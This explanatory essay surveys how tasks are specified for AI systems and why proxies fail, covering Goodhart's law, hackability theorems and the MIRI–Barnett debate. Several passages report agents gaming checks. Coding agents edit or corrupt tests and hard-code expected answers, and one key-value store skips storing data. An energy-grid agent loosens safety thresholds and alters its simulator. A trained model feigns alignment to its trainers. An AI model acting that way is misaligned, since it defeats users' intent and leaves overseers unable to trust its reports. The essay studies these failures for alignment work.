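# Which tasks can be specified well enough for AI to pursue human preferences safely

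## What it takes to specify a task

Specifying a task for an AI system means conveying what a person wants in enough detail that the system does it without causing harm along the way. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, but it is much older than AI. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) traces it to software engineering, where Frederick Brooks stressed how hard it is to decide precisely what to build, and to economics, where incomplete contract theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover every contingency. AI makes the problem more pressing because AI systems produce work faster than people can review it, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes of programming.

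The *intent* is what the person who sets a task wants, including what they would object to but did not mention. The *specification* is everything that conveys the intent to the system: instructions, examples, rewards and limits. Nobody can measure intent directly, so people measure a stand-in called the *proxy*, such as a test result or a rating. The *grader* does the scoring and may be a program, a proof checker, a person or another AI model.

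### One request, from wish to result

A programmer might tell a coding agent, an AI system that can read, edit and run software, to "make this program pass its tests". The tests are small programs that run the main one on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected answers.

A programmer who asks an AI to make failing tests pass wants a program that works. But deleting the tests would arguably satisfy the request, as would writing the expected answers into the code. The programmer would object to both, and to a repair that broke another feature, but left these objections out because they seemed obvious. Krentsel and colleagues think written requirements drift from intent through omission, as in this case, ambiguity ("prioritize VIP traffic" can mean one thing to a networking team and another to a billing team), conflict between requirements, and change over time. People also discover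 what they want by seeing results. Someone may realize only after an agent has processed a four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. Some instructions also contain little information. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined coding tasks drawn from real software projects and found some instructions that were only a few words long and others that pointed to private Slack discussions the agent could not open.

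Next, somebody has to turn the instruction into a grader, which in this case is a set of tests. Tests can be too loose, so that a broken program passes, or too strict, so that a working one fails. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, looks for loose tests by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether the agent's tests fail. In one case it replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returned zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had tested the function on messages that the program had already seen, for which zero was the right answer, so the broken program passed. Agents in this benchmark rarely tested what a program should not do or what should stay unchanged, which is much of what the programmer in the example left unsaid.

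Strict tests are common too, at least among hard tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The audit found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI picked tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, so the figure does not describe the benchmark as a whole.

*Intent Formalization* proposes that AI systems translate informal wishes into formal specifications that a machine can check. This would remove ambiguity from every later step, but the translation has to be right. Results on a related task are mixed. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four coding agents, including ones built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 291 written specifications to turn into checks, and none produced faithful checks for more than 63% of them. Many of the false alarms came from checks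 that were stricter than the specification. Detecting a mismatch between an instruction and its tests is also hard. The Qwen Team built an AI judge of task quality and compared its judgments with human labels, using a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The judge scored 91 to 95 on whether an instruction was clear, but 75 to 81 on whether the tests matched it.

The next step is training, usually by reinforcement learning. The system, called the "policy", attempts a task, the grader returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Repeating this many times can make the system skilled. But the programmer's intent affects training only through the reward. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy optimises the reward that the designer implemented, even if the designer had something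 else in mind. Search also selects for a high score, but without training, as when an agent keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard training or search pushes towards a higher score.

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between what the reward pays for and what the designer intended. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put it more exactly: a proxy is misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy by a route that defeats the intent; older texts call it specification gaming. A formal version from Skalse and colleagues, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, concerns the proxy itself. Write P(x) for how well a policy x does by the proxy and T(x) for how well it does by the true objective. The proxy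 is *hackable* if there are two policies a and b such that

P(b) > P(a) but T(b) < T(a).

Suppose policy a repairs programs honestly and succeeds nine times in ten, while policy b always copies the expected answers into the code. Policy b scores 1 on the tests and policy a scores 0.9, but the programmer gets a value of 0.9 from policy a and nothing from policy b.

Writers differ on which borderline cases count as reward hacking. Krentsel and colleagues apply the term when the process selects a program because its bad behaviour improves its score, as when an agent gains speed by removing the locks that keep parallel processes from corrupting each other's data. They would not count a fault that merely slips past thin tests.

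Agents do take such routes. In ImpossibleBench, an experiment that *SpecGuard* (2026) describes, researchers corrupted tests so that they contradicted the task description. The agents commonly edited the tests or hard-coded the expected outputs instead of reporting the contradiction. Whether training encourages such behaviour depends on whether it is rewarded. In the Qwen Team's runs, about 4% of attempts retrieved an existing solution, and those passed 72% of the time, against 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests' expected answers passed only 47% of the time. Training only on whether attempts pass would presumably encourage retrieval and discourage tampering, though these are weak correlations from one model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It placed language models in small text worlds with a visible reward and a hidden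 safety score, and training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A program can pass every test and still fail in real use. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold gain and its program passed every correctness test, but the program did not store the benchmark's values. They were predictable, so it regenerated them when they were requested. The researchers admit that they had not thought to require the store to keep what clients put in it. The test data also did not resemble real data, and fixing either problem would have left the other in place. A mathematical proof would not have helped, since it can only establish that a program meets the written requirements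 under the assumed conditions.

### Four ways in which tasks differ

How much goes missing along this path depends on the task, and tasks differ in at least four separate ways.

A task is *crisp* if it has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, and *fuzzy* if it lacks such criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, uses the terms this way.

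Fuzzy tasks vary in how well people can supervise them. It is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. A task is *hard to supervise* when people systematically misjudge the results, rather than just disagree about them. Asking more people does not fix this, because they tend to err in the same direction.

A *bounded* task is one that a system can complete in a limited space and time with limited effort. An *open-ended* task has no point of completion, or has means and results that nobody can list in advance.

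Stakes are the fourth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a precise account in *low stakes alignment*: a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average over a long period matters. Developers can then let the system err, collect the errors and retrain. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain on the results, and T the number of decisions in all. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, of no more than the order of

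ρk√T.

The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But the bound is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total stakes. The standard proof does not cover neural networks, and Christiano argues only that something similar should hold for them. He also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes, because thousands of small changes that people do not understand can make things worse.

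Here is a rough placement of six tasks.

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | Supervision | Bounded or open-ended | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | Crisp on dates and price, fuzzy on taste | Easy | Bounded | Low |
| Tidying a room | Fuzzy | Easy for the owner | Bounded | Low, unless something precious goes in the bin |
| Fixing a bug | Mostly crisp | Usually easy | Bounded | Low in a hobby project, high in a hospital |
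| Proving a theorem | Crisp | Easy with a proof checker | Ends with the proof, after an unknown amount of effort | Usually low |
| Writing a policy brief | Fuzzy | Easy for style, often hard for forecasts | Bounded | Depends on who acts on it |
| Inventing a technology | Fuzzy at the outset; a prototype's performance may be crisp | Often hard | Open-ended | Often high |

A task can do well in one column and poorly in another. Tidying a room is less precisely defined than proving a theorem but much easier to finish. A policy brief has a page limit and a deadline, but its readers may still be unable to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good. A goal can also be precise but have no end point. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* gives the example "make as many paperclips as possible", where progress is easy to count but the task is never finished.

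Whether a fuzzy task can be graded usefully can also depend on the stakes. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that it is hard to judge in isolation whether a research idea is good, but in AI capabilities research the answer eventually shows up in benchmark scores. We can't safely get such feedback on whether a superintelligent system is misaligned, because the decisive experiment would be to deploy it.

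"Everyday task" is a loose label that usually suggests a job that is bounded, low-stakes and easy to judge. Anyone who claims that such tasks are safe should say which of these properties makes them safe, because a job can have one without the others. For example, a coding agent with access to a hospital's records may have a bounded job with high stakes.

### Narrow and ambitious preferences

Tasks also differ in how much of a person's values the system needs to learn. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, distinguishes *narrow* preferences about how a particular task should go from *ambitious* preferences about how the world should go over the very long term. A narrow preference might be to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. A system that had learned a person's ambitious preferences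 could keep pursuing that person's goals after their death.

Ambitious preferences are hard to specify partly because people do not have settled ones. They give inconsistent answers about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and a system would have to extend those answers to technologies and kinds of creature that nobody has yet encountered. The standard for narrow preferences is lower. Where a person's wishes are vague, Christiano is content if the system does at least as well as a human would and makes only changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements.

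Christiano also raises the obvious objection that a clever enough machine could make far better long-term plans than humans can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He replies that narrow preferences cover more than they seem to, and include aims such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems and better understanding what one wants. His use of "narrow" is therefore broader than that of *What is narrow value learning?*, which uses it to mean producing wanted behaviour in a limited domain, with no expectation that the behaviour carries over to new circumstances. Christiano counts staying in control of AI systems as a narrow preference even though it is hardly confined to one domain.

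The hope for bounded tasks depends on this distinction. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that an adequate description of "cure cancer", one that rules out killing the patients and other side effects, might be simpler than a description of everything people value. Even so, it says that building a system for limited tasks might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

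### Knowing what is wanted and being moved to do it

A good specification can still fail, because a system may represent a person's intent accurately but act on something else. For example, a language model might explain, if asked, why no programmer wants hard-coded answers, and then hard-code them when nothing else passes the tests. A longer instruction does little for such a model. Longer instructions and the chance to ask questions help when a model doesn't know what the person wants.

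One cause is a misspecified reward, which reinforces the shortcut. Another is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system pursues goals that conflict with those the training objective encoded. For example, an agent might train only on programs with tests so thorough that they pass only when the program works. The reward would be accurate, but the agent could learn either to pass the tests or to make the program work. We could tell which goal it had learned only by giving it a program with less thorough tests.

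Good behaviour is also ambiguous. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that some apparently safe behaviour in its text worlds could reflect a misunderstanding of the situation rather than a commitment to safety. One correct result is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do when the shortcut is easier or the grader is worse.

Which tasks can people specify well enough for an AI system to carry them out safely, given what it knows and what its training has led it to do? If bounded tasks qualify, can AI do them safely before people solve the same problems for open-ended work?

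## Why an incomplete objective fails when it is pursued hard

Suppose someone has a budget of 10 to divide between two goods, a and b, and the true value of a division is

V = ln a + ln b.

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and running out of either good is disastrous. The person asks an AI system to maximize a but forgets to mention b.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value |
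|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first, increasing the proxy also increases the value. Raising a from 1 to 5 increases the value from 2.20 to 3.22, because a is scarce and b is plentiful. After that, the loss of b lowers the value by more than the added a raises it, and when a reaches 9.9 the value is about −0.01, far below the starting point. The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

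This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses exams as an example. Marks usually track what students know, but students with enough at stake may also cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish. Choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky measurement errors (regressional). A relationship that holds over an ordinary range may fail outside it (extremal), which is roughly what happens to the budget. Raising a measure does not advance the goal if the measure never caused it (causal), and other agents may game a measure on purpose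 (adversarial).

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalise the budget example. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits the feasible combinations, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes, and the robot maximises the proxy within the constraint.

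Suppose the robot stops in a state where some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. It could score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, so it has not finished. The robot needs no hostility towards the omitted attribute to do this, because the attribute takes up resources without adding to the score.

This alone doesn't prove any harm. If nothing could push b below 2 in the budget example, the proxy would reach its maximum at a = 8, where the value is 2.77, still better than the 2.20 at the start. The main theorem therefore has two conditions. The first, loosely, is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute guarantee this, given some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute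 can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, utility eventually ends up below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but their proxy includes only the first two, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, the designers' utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

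The paper analyses two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Practical versions penalise side effects. But the designer has to protect many attributes without knowing what they are, and protecting them can use up resources that could improve the proxy. In the budget example, a system that must keep b at 9 has nothing left to spend on a.

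The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person compares how much utility a little more of each attribute would add, relative to how much of the constraint it would use up. In the budget example, this ratio is 1/a for one good and 1/b for the other. At the start, it is 1 for a and 1/9 for b, so the proxy should count only a. The ratios are equal at a = 5, and the person should stop there.

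For this to work, the robot must not waste resources, and it must lower the attributes its objective omits only to raise the ones it counts. If it might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and leave them able to change its objective. Combining the two remedies leads to the best feasible state in theory, but it requires solving the practical problems of both.

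The second remedy suits some tasks much better than others. A traveller can look at an itinerary before paying for it and say what is missing, but someone who commissions a new technology may not learn what the objective left out until people have used it for years.

### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A more demanding question is whether a proxy could be safe however hard a system pursues it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if a worse policy never has a higher expected proxy score than a better one. The proxy in the previous section was hackable, because the cheating repairer had a higher expected score than the honest one.

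One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot has to pick a definite set of rooms. The kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts, so leaving it out can never reverse a ranking.

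That safety disappears if the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads. This policy earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy now ranks a worse policy above a better one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose by chance), a proxy reward is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is the same for every policy, or if both rank all policies in the same order.

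The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each situation by the reward for doing so, then adding up the results. We can treat each policy as a point in space and each reward as an arrow, with a policy scoring higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. If two arrows point in different directions, some change to the policy raises its score on one reward and lowers its score on the other. That change is possible whenever the policy has room to move in every direction. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't rule out such changes, because these policies still have room around them.

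Skalse and colleagues conclude that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies do not all lie on one line. If they do, a second reward can only rank them in the same order, reverse the order or rank them all equally.

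This guarantee is limited because the proxy it provides may differ from the true reward only in ranking two policies as equal. The proof constructs the proxy by gradually rotating the true reward vector until two policies tie. In a small environment with four deterministic policies, it was possible to make exactly two of them equal, but equating three made the whole reward constant. Finding an unhackable proxy may therefore require knowing almost the entire true ranking of policies, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a proxy.

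Cleaning three rooms is a tightly bounded task, yet a coin toss was enough to make its proxy hackable. Language models also choose their words partly by chance, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts, so even a short task leaves a continuous range of policies. A vetted list is closer to the finite case. If a system can only choose one of five approved itineraries, a person can compare the proxy's ranking with their own. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison to two policies, proving that its repaired proxy is unhackable between the policy that maximises that proxy and a reference policy.

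Bounding a task can also limit the damage. The cleaning robot's worst policy leaves only three rooms dirty. The definition of hackability doesn't account for severity, so any reversal in the ranking counts, whether it results in a dirty kitchen or a death.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that the reward for a narrow task is invariably hackable when treated as a proxy for everything a person values. But they call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because it gives a low score to a policy that ignores the dishes and solves climate change, yet a robot is unlikely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

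*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking should start from a reasonable proxy and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that a policy gains less from the flaws of any one of them.

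### What happened as agents grew more capable

The theorem shows that failure is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran one of the first systematic studies, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a Covid epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. They made agents more capable mainly by making the neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

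In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the highway outnumbered those trying to join it, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The behavior changed suddenly at a certain network size, so extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

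The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and the behaviour shifted abruptly in four of those. The outcome seems to have depended on the kind of error.

| Error in the proxy | Cases | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| A different quantity standing in for the goal | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Nine hand-built cases can't establish a rule, but they fit the theory. Giving a quantity too little weight in the objective only reduces the reward for it, while leaving it out removes that reward entirely.

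Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking in cases where the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, although the correlation was negative in the highway case. A proxy that tracks the goal during ordinary behaviour may therefore still be unsafe to maximise.

Some of the five failures are debatable. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the study counted this as a failure because it used the cost of treatment as the true reward. Many patients would prefer an agent that optimized the proxy. The agents were also small networks trained for a single task, so the study is better evidence of how reward hacking can appear than of how often it occurs in current systems.

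Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often optimising a proxy reward first raises the true reward and later lowers it. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees, drew pairs of random rewards, and built proxies at varying distances from the true reward. As they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points.

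The proposed explanation uses the same geometry. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that most increases the proxy reward. At first this usually increases the true reward too. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The true reward fell less for agents that gave less weight to distant rewards, which modestly supports keeping tasks short.

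The 19.3% figure can't be applied to real tasks, because nobody chooses rewards at random. The real rate could be lower, because designers try to write good proxies, or higher, because real systems have many more ways to act than an agent on a small grid. The figure also leaves out cases in which the true reward never fell but never got very high.

### Errors at the extremes

Whether hard optimisation helps or harms also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

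U = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the error. If an output has an extremely high score, is that because it is extremely good or because the error is extremely large?

Whether optimising a proxy also raises the true value depends on whether the value or the proxy's error is more likely to be extreme. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as people's heights, extreme values become rare very quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* one, such as wealth, a single case can be far larger than the rest. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the value, and the value has no upper limit, optimising the proxy can raise the value indefinitely. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error, while being no more useful than the model it started from. Because these outputs are rare, the policy behaves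 almost exactly like the original model, so a penalty for differing from that model may not prevent the problem.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a further possibility, in which optimising harder lowers the expected value. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation goes from useful to useless and then to harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score text in place of a person, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. This suggests, but does not prove, that the errors have light tails too. But they doubt that error and value are independent in practice, and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

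A reward with a maximum rules out the catastrophic case, which favours tasks with a pass-or-fail check, but only in this respect. A program can still get the maximum reward by copying the expected answers, even without an enormous error.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) provides a small example from legal reasoning. Its proxy rewarded surface features of an answer and did not penalise declining to take a position. The paper proves that the best policy under such a proxy is never to commit. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and remained non-committal. On 84 held-out examples, the proxy score rose but correctness did not. This is closer to useless optimisation than to the collapse in the budget example.

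### Goals compressed into scores

Wang and colleagues trace all such failures to compression. A person wants many things from an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, and a grader reduces them to a single score, so different behaviours inevitably share a score. For instance, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

The survey describes two other factors that make this worse. First, training pushes a model towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. Second, when models and graders adapt to each other during training, they may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The survey predicts that as models become more capable, they will move from exploiting surface features, such as length, to faking their reasoning, then to manipulating the grader's biases, and finally to tampering with the tests, logs or tools that people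 use to observe the work.

This is a helpful way to organise known cases, but the survey's claim that reward hacking is inevitable under compression is too strong. Four of Pan's nine proxies did no harm. The cleaning proxy that left out the kitchen was also compressed, yet it was unhackable as long as the robot couldn't randomise. A better test of a grader is to look for the worst behaviour that would still get full marks and ask whether it is easier than doing the job. Many bad behaviours would get full marks from a grader that rewards legal citations, but perhaps none would from a proof checker.

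### How much a designer would have to say

If omissions cause the trouble, a designer could try to leave out less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information a safe objective would need. They consider objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them, and agents that know their environment and maximise the objective fully. Under their assumptions, the number of bits that the objective must contain about the designer's preferences is at least

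D / p.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome named in advance. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value an agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p reflects the need for fallbacks. Any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p of them.

If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective would yield 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The bound is then 8 bits when p is one half and 4 billion bits when p is one in a billion. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers for a coding agent that operates a company's software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

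In one thought experiment, a capable agent runs the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The designers could forbid either trick once they had seen it, but they couldn't list every other one in advance. An incompetent agent would do little damage because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

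The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and the researchers argue that the bound could still be enormous. But real preferences are much more regular than either theorem assumes, and someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them.

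The designer must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, which excludes the regular revisions that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, and the agent must fully maximise that objective. Weaker optimisation can lead to better outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information can support a proxy that leaves the designer better off than before, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this "Goldilocks' law", and they acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign.

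The formula also suggests why some tasks need much less specification than others. A capable assistant can probably arrange "an appointment on Tuesday at three", so p is high and a few fallbacks are enough. Curing a disease needs far more specification, because nobody can name in advance the particular course of events by which a research programme will do it. But an outcome in this model includes everything the agent later observes, not just the calendar entry. The appointment is therefore easy to specify only if the assistant leaves the rest of the world much as it was and doesn't, for example, cancel someone else's operation to free the slot.

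## Everyday requests and what a language model fills in

People often give AI assistants one-line requests and usually get roughly what they wanted, although one line can't list everything they would object to. The theorems about omitted attributes are consistent with this because they apply to a system that maximises its objective as written, whereas a language model also uses expectations about what people who make such a request normally want.

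Suppose an office worker tells an assistant, "Order lunch for Thursday's team meeting."

| Part of the intent | Where the assistant can find it |
|---|---|
| Lunch, on Thursday, for the team meeting | The request |
| Enough food for everyone, at an ordinary price, arriving before the meeting starts | Common expectations |
| The time, the room and the number of people | The calendar, if the assistant can read it |
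| The budget, a colleague's nut allergy, whether to impress a visiting client | The user, or someone the user can ask |

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request *underspecified* when the request and its context together don't determine the intended actions. The same sentence can therefore be enough for an assistant that ordered the last ten team lunches but far too little for a new one. General knowledge helps a little even with the last row. The assistant can't infer from it who has an allergy, but it can infer that somebody might, and that a wrong guess about nuts is worse than one about mustard.

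This knowledge comes mostly from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of human writing. That writing includes complaints about late deliveries and apologies to vegetarians who were given nothing to eat, so a model that predicts it well has learned a lot about what people expect of lunch. But a model with no other training might respond to the request by adding another item, as if continuing a to-do list. Later training teaches it to act on the request. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with the reward model. Developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it already has the same common expectations before it learns from people's comparisons.

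### Did GPT-4 make values easier to specify?

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, used to illustrate the alignment problem with wishes that go wrong. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a machine can grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about.

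In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made these writers more optimistic. He claimed that MIRI had expected two separate difficulties: producing an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and getting an AI to care about maximising it. Many readers thought he was saying that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values, a misreading he later blamed partly on his own careless wording.

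Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards removing the first difficulty. Anyone can describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it is good and get a sensible answer. His argument depends on people being able to read that answer, because a system that understood human values but lied about them, or stayed silent, would be useless as a specification. He also pointed out that GPT-4 generally does what users mean, even when their words could be read another way.

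Barnett's evidence about MIRI's earlier views is mostly textual. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and in a 2017 talk he treated choosing the objective and making the system pursue it as separate tasks. Barnett also anticipated the reply that human-level judgement isn't good enough. He argued that the story about the mother concerns judgements the wisher would already make, such as preferring her unharmed to badly burned.

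Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger disputed this account. Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find human judgements hard to predict. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions of human wishes to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't help with the main problem.

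In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger said he expects AI systems to acquire accurate beliefs more easily than good preferences. He argued that a system that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, so training for general competence tends to correct the fault, whereas a system that cares less about human welfare needn't be any worse at astrophysics. One commenter objected that developers can penalise bad preferences as directly as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might work out that pleasing its trainers serves that goal, and would then earn the same reward as an AI that shared their goals. This shows that reward alone may fail to distinguish the two systems, but not that training is likely to produce the deceptive one.

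Bensinger also doubted that a readable source of human judgement achieves much. He argued that "Phone a random stranger and ask what's good" is a short specification too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Other commenters found the comparison unfair because a stranger lacks context and is far too slow to consult on every decision, whereas developers could build a language model into the system itself.

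Soares objected to Barnett's standard. He thought the hard part of specifying values had always been finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimises for them, rather than knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could state such concepts directly, but allowed that sufficiently careful people could arrive at them indirectly.

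Barnett has a reasonable case on the history. Bensinger himself described choosing the right goal as a smaller but real difficulty on top of aiming an AI at any goal, and admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. But the history doesn't settle how good a specification has to be, which depends on what people use it for.

### Understanding, judging and optimising

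For ordinary matters, current models clearly understand most of what people want. A model knows that twelve people need more than three sandwiches.

It is less clear whether the model's judgement can serve as a specification. A second model could check the lunch order against common expectations and catch the missing sandwiches, but not an allergy nobody had mentioned. It might also struggle to write down its standards in advance, just as coding agents struggled to turn written specifications into checks.

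A language model's judgement must be much more accurate when another system optimises against it. If a model picks the best of ten menus from local caterers, it may misjudge one slightly, but all ten describe food that people eat. If another system searches millions of possible menus for the one that the model scores highest, the search will favour good meals but also any wording that the model overrates. The winning menu might then describe an inedible meal. The model's score is a proxy for the quality of the meal, so what is known about maximising flawed proxies applies to it.

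Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary use, which is mostly like choosing from the ten menus, while Soares is worried about the search. GPT-4's good answers are therefore strong evidence that AI can carry out everyday requests, but weak evidence that its judgement would be safe to maximise. Bensinger goes further, arguing that even small tasks are unnatural goals for a powerful optimiser.

### Preferences or norms

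Barnett and his critics all took human preferences or values as the thing to specify. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think this is the wrong target. Preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, some of which may be impossible to weigh on one scale. Standard theories of rational choice also don't address which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those norms.

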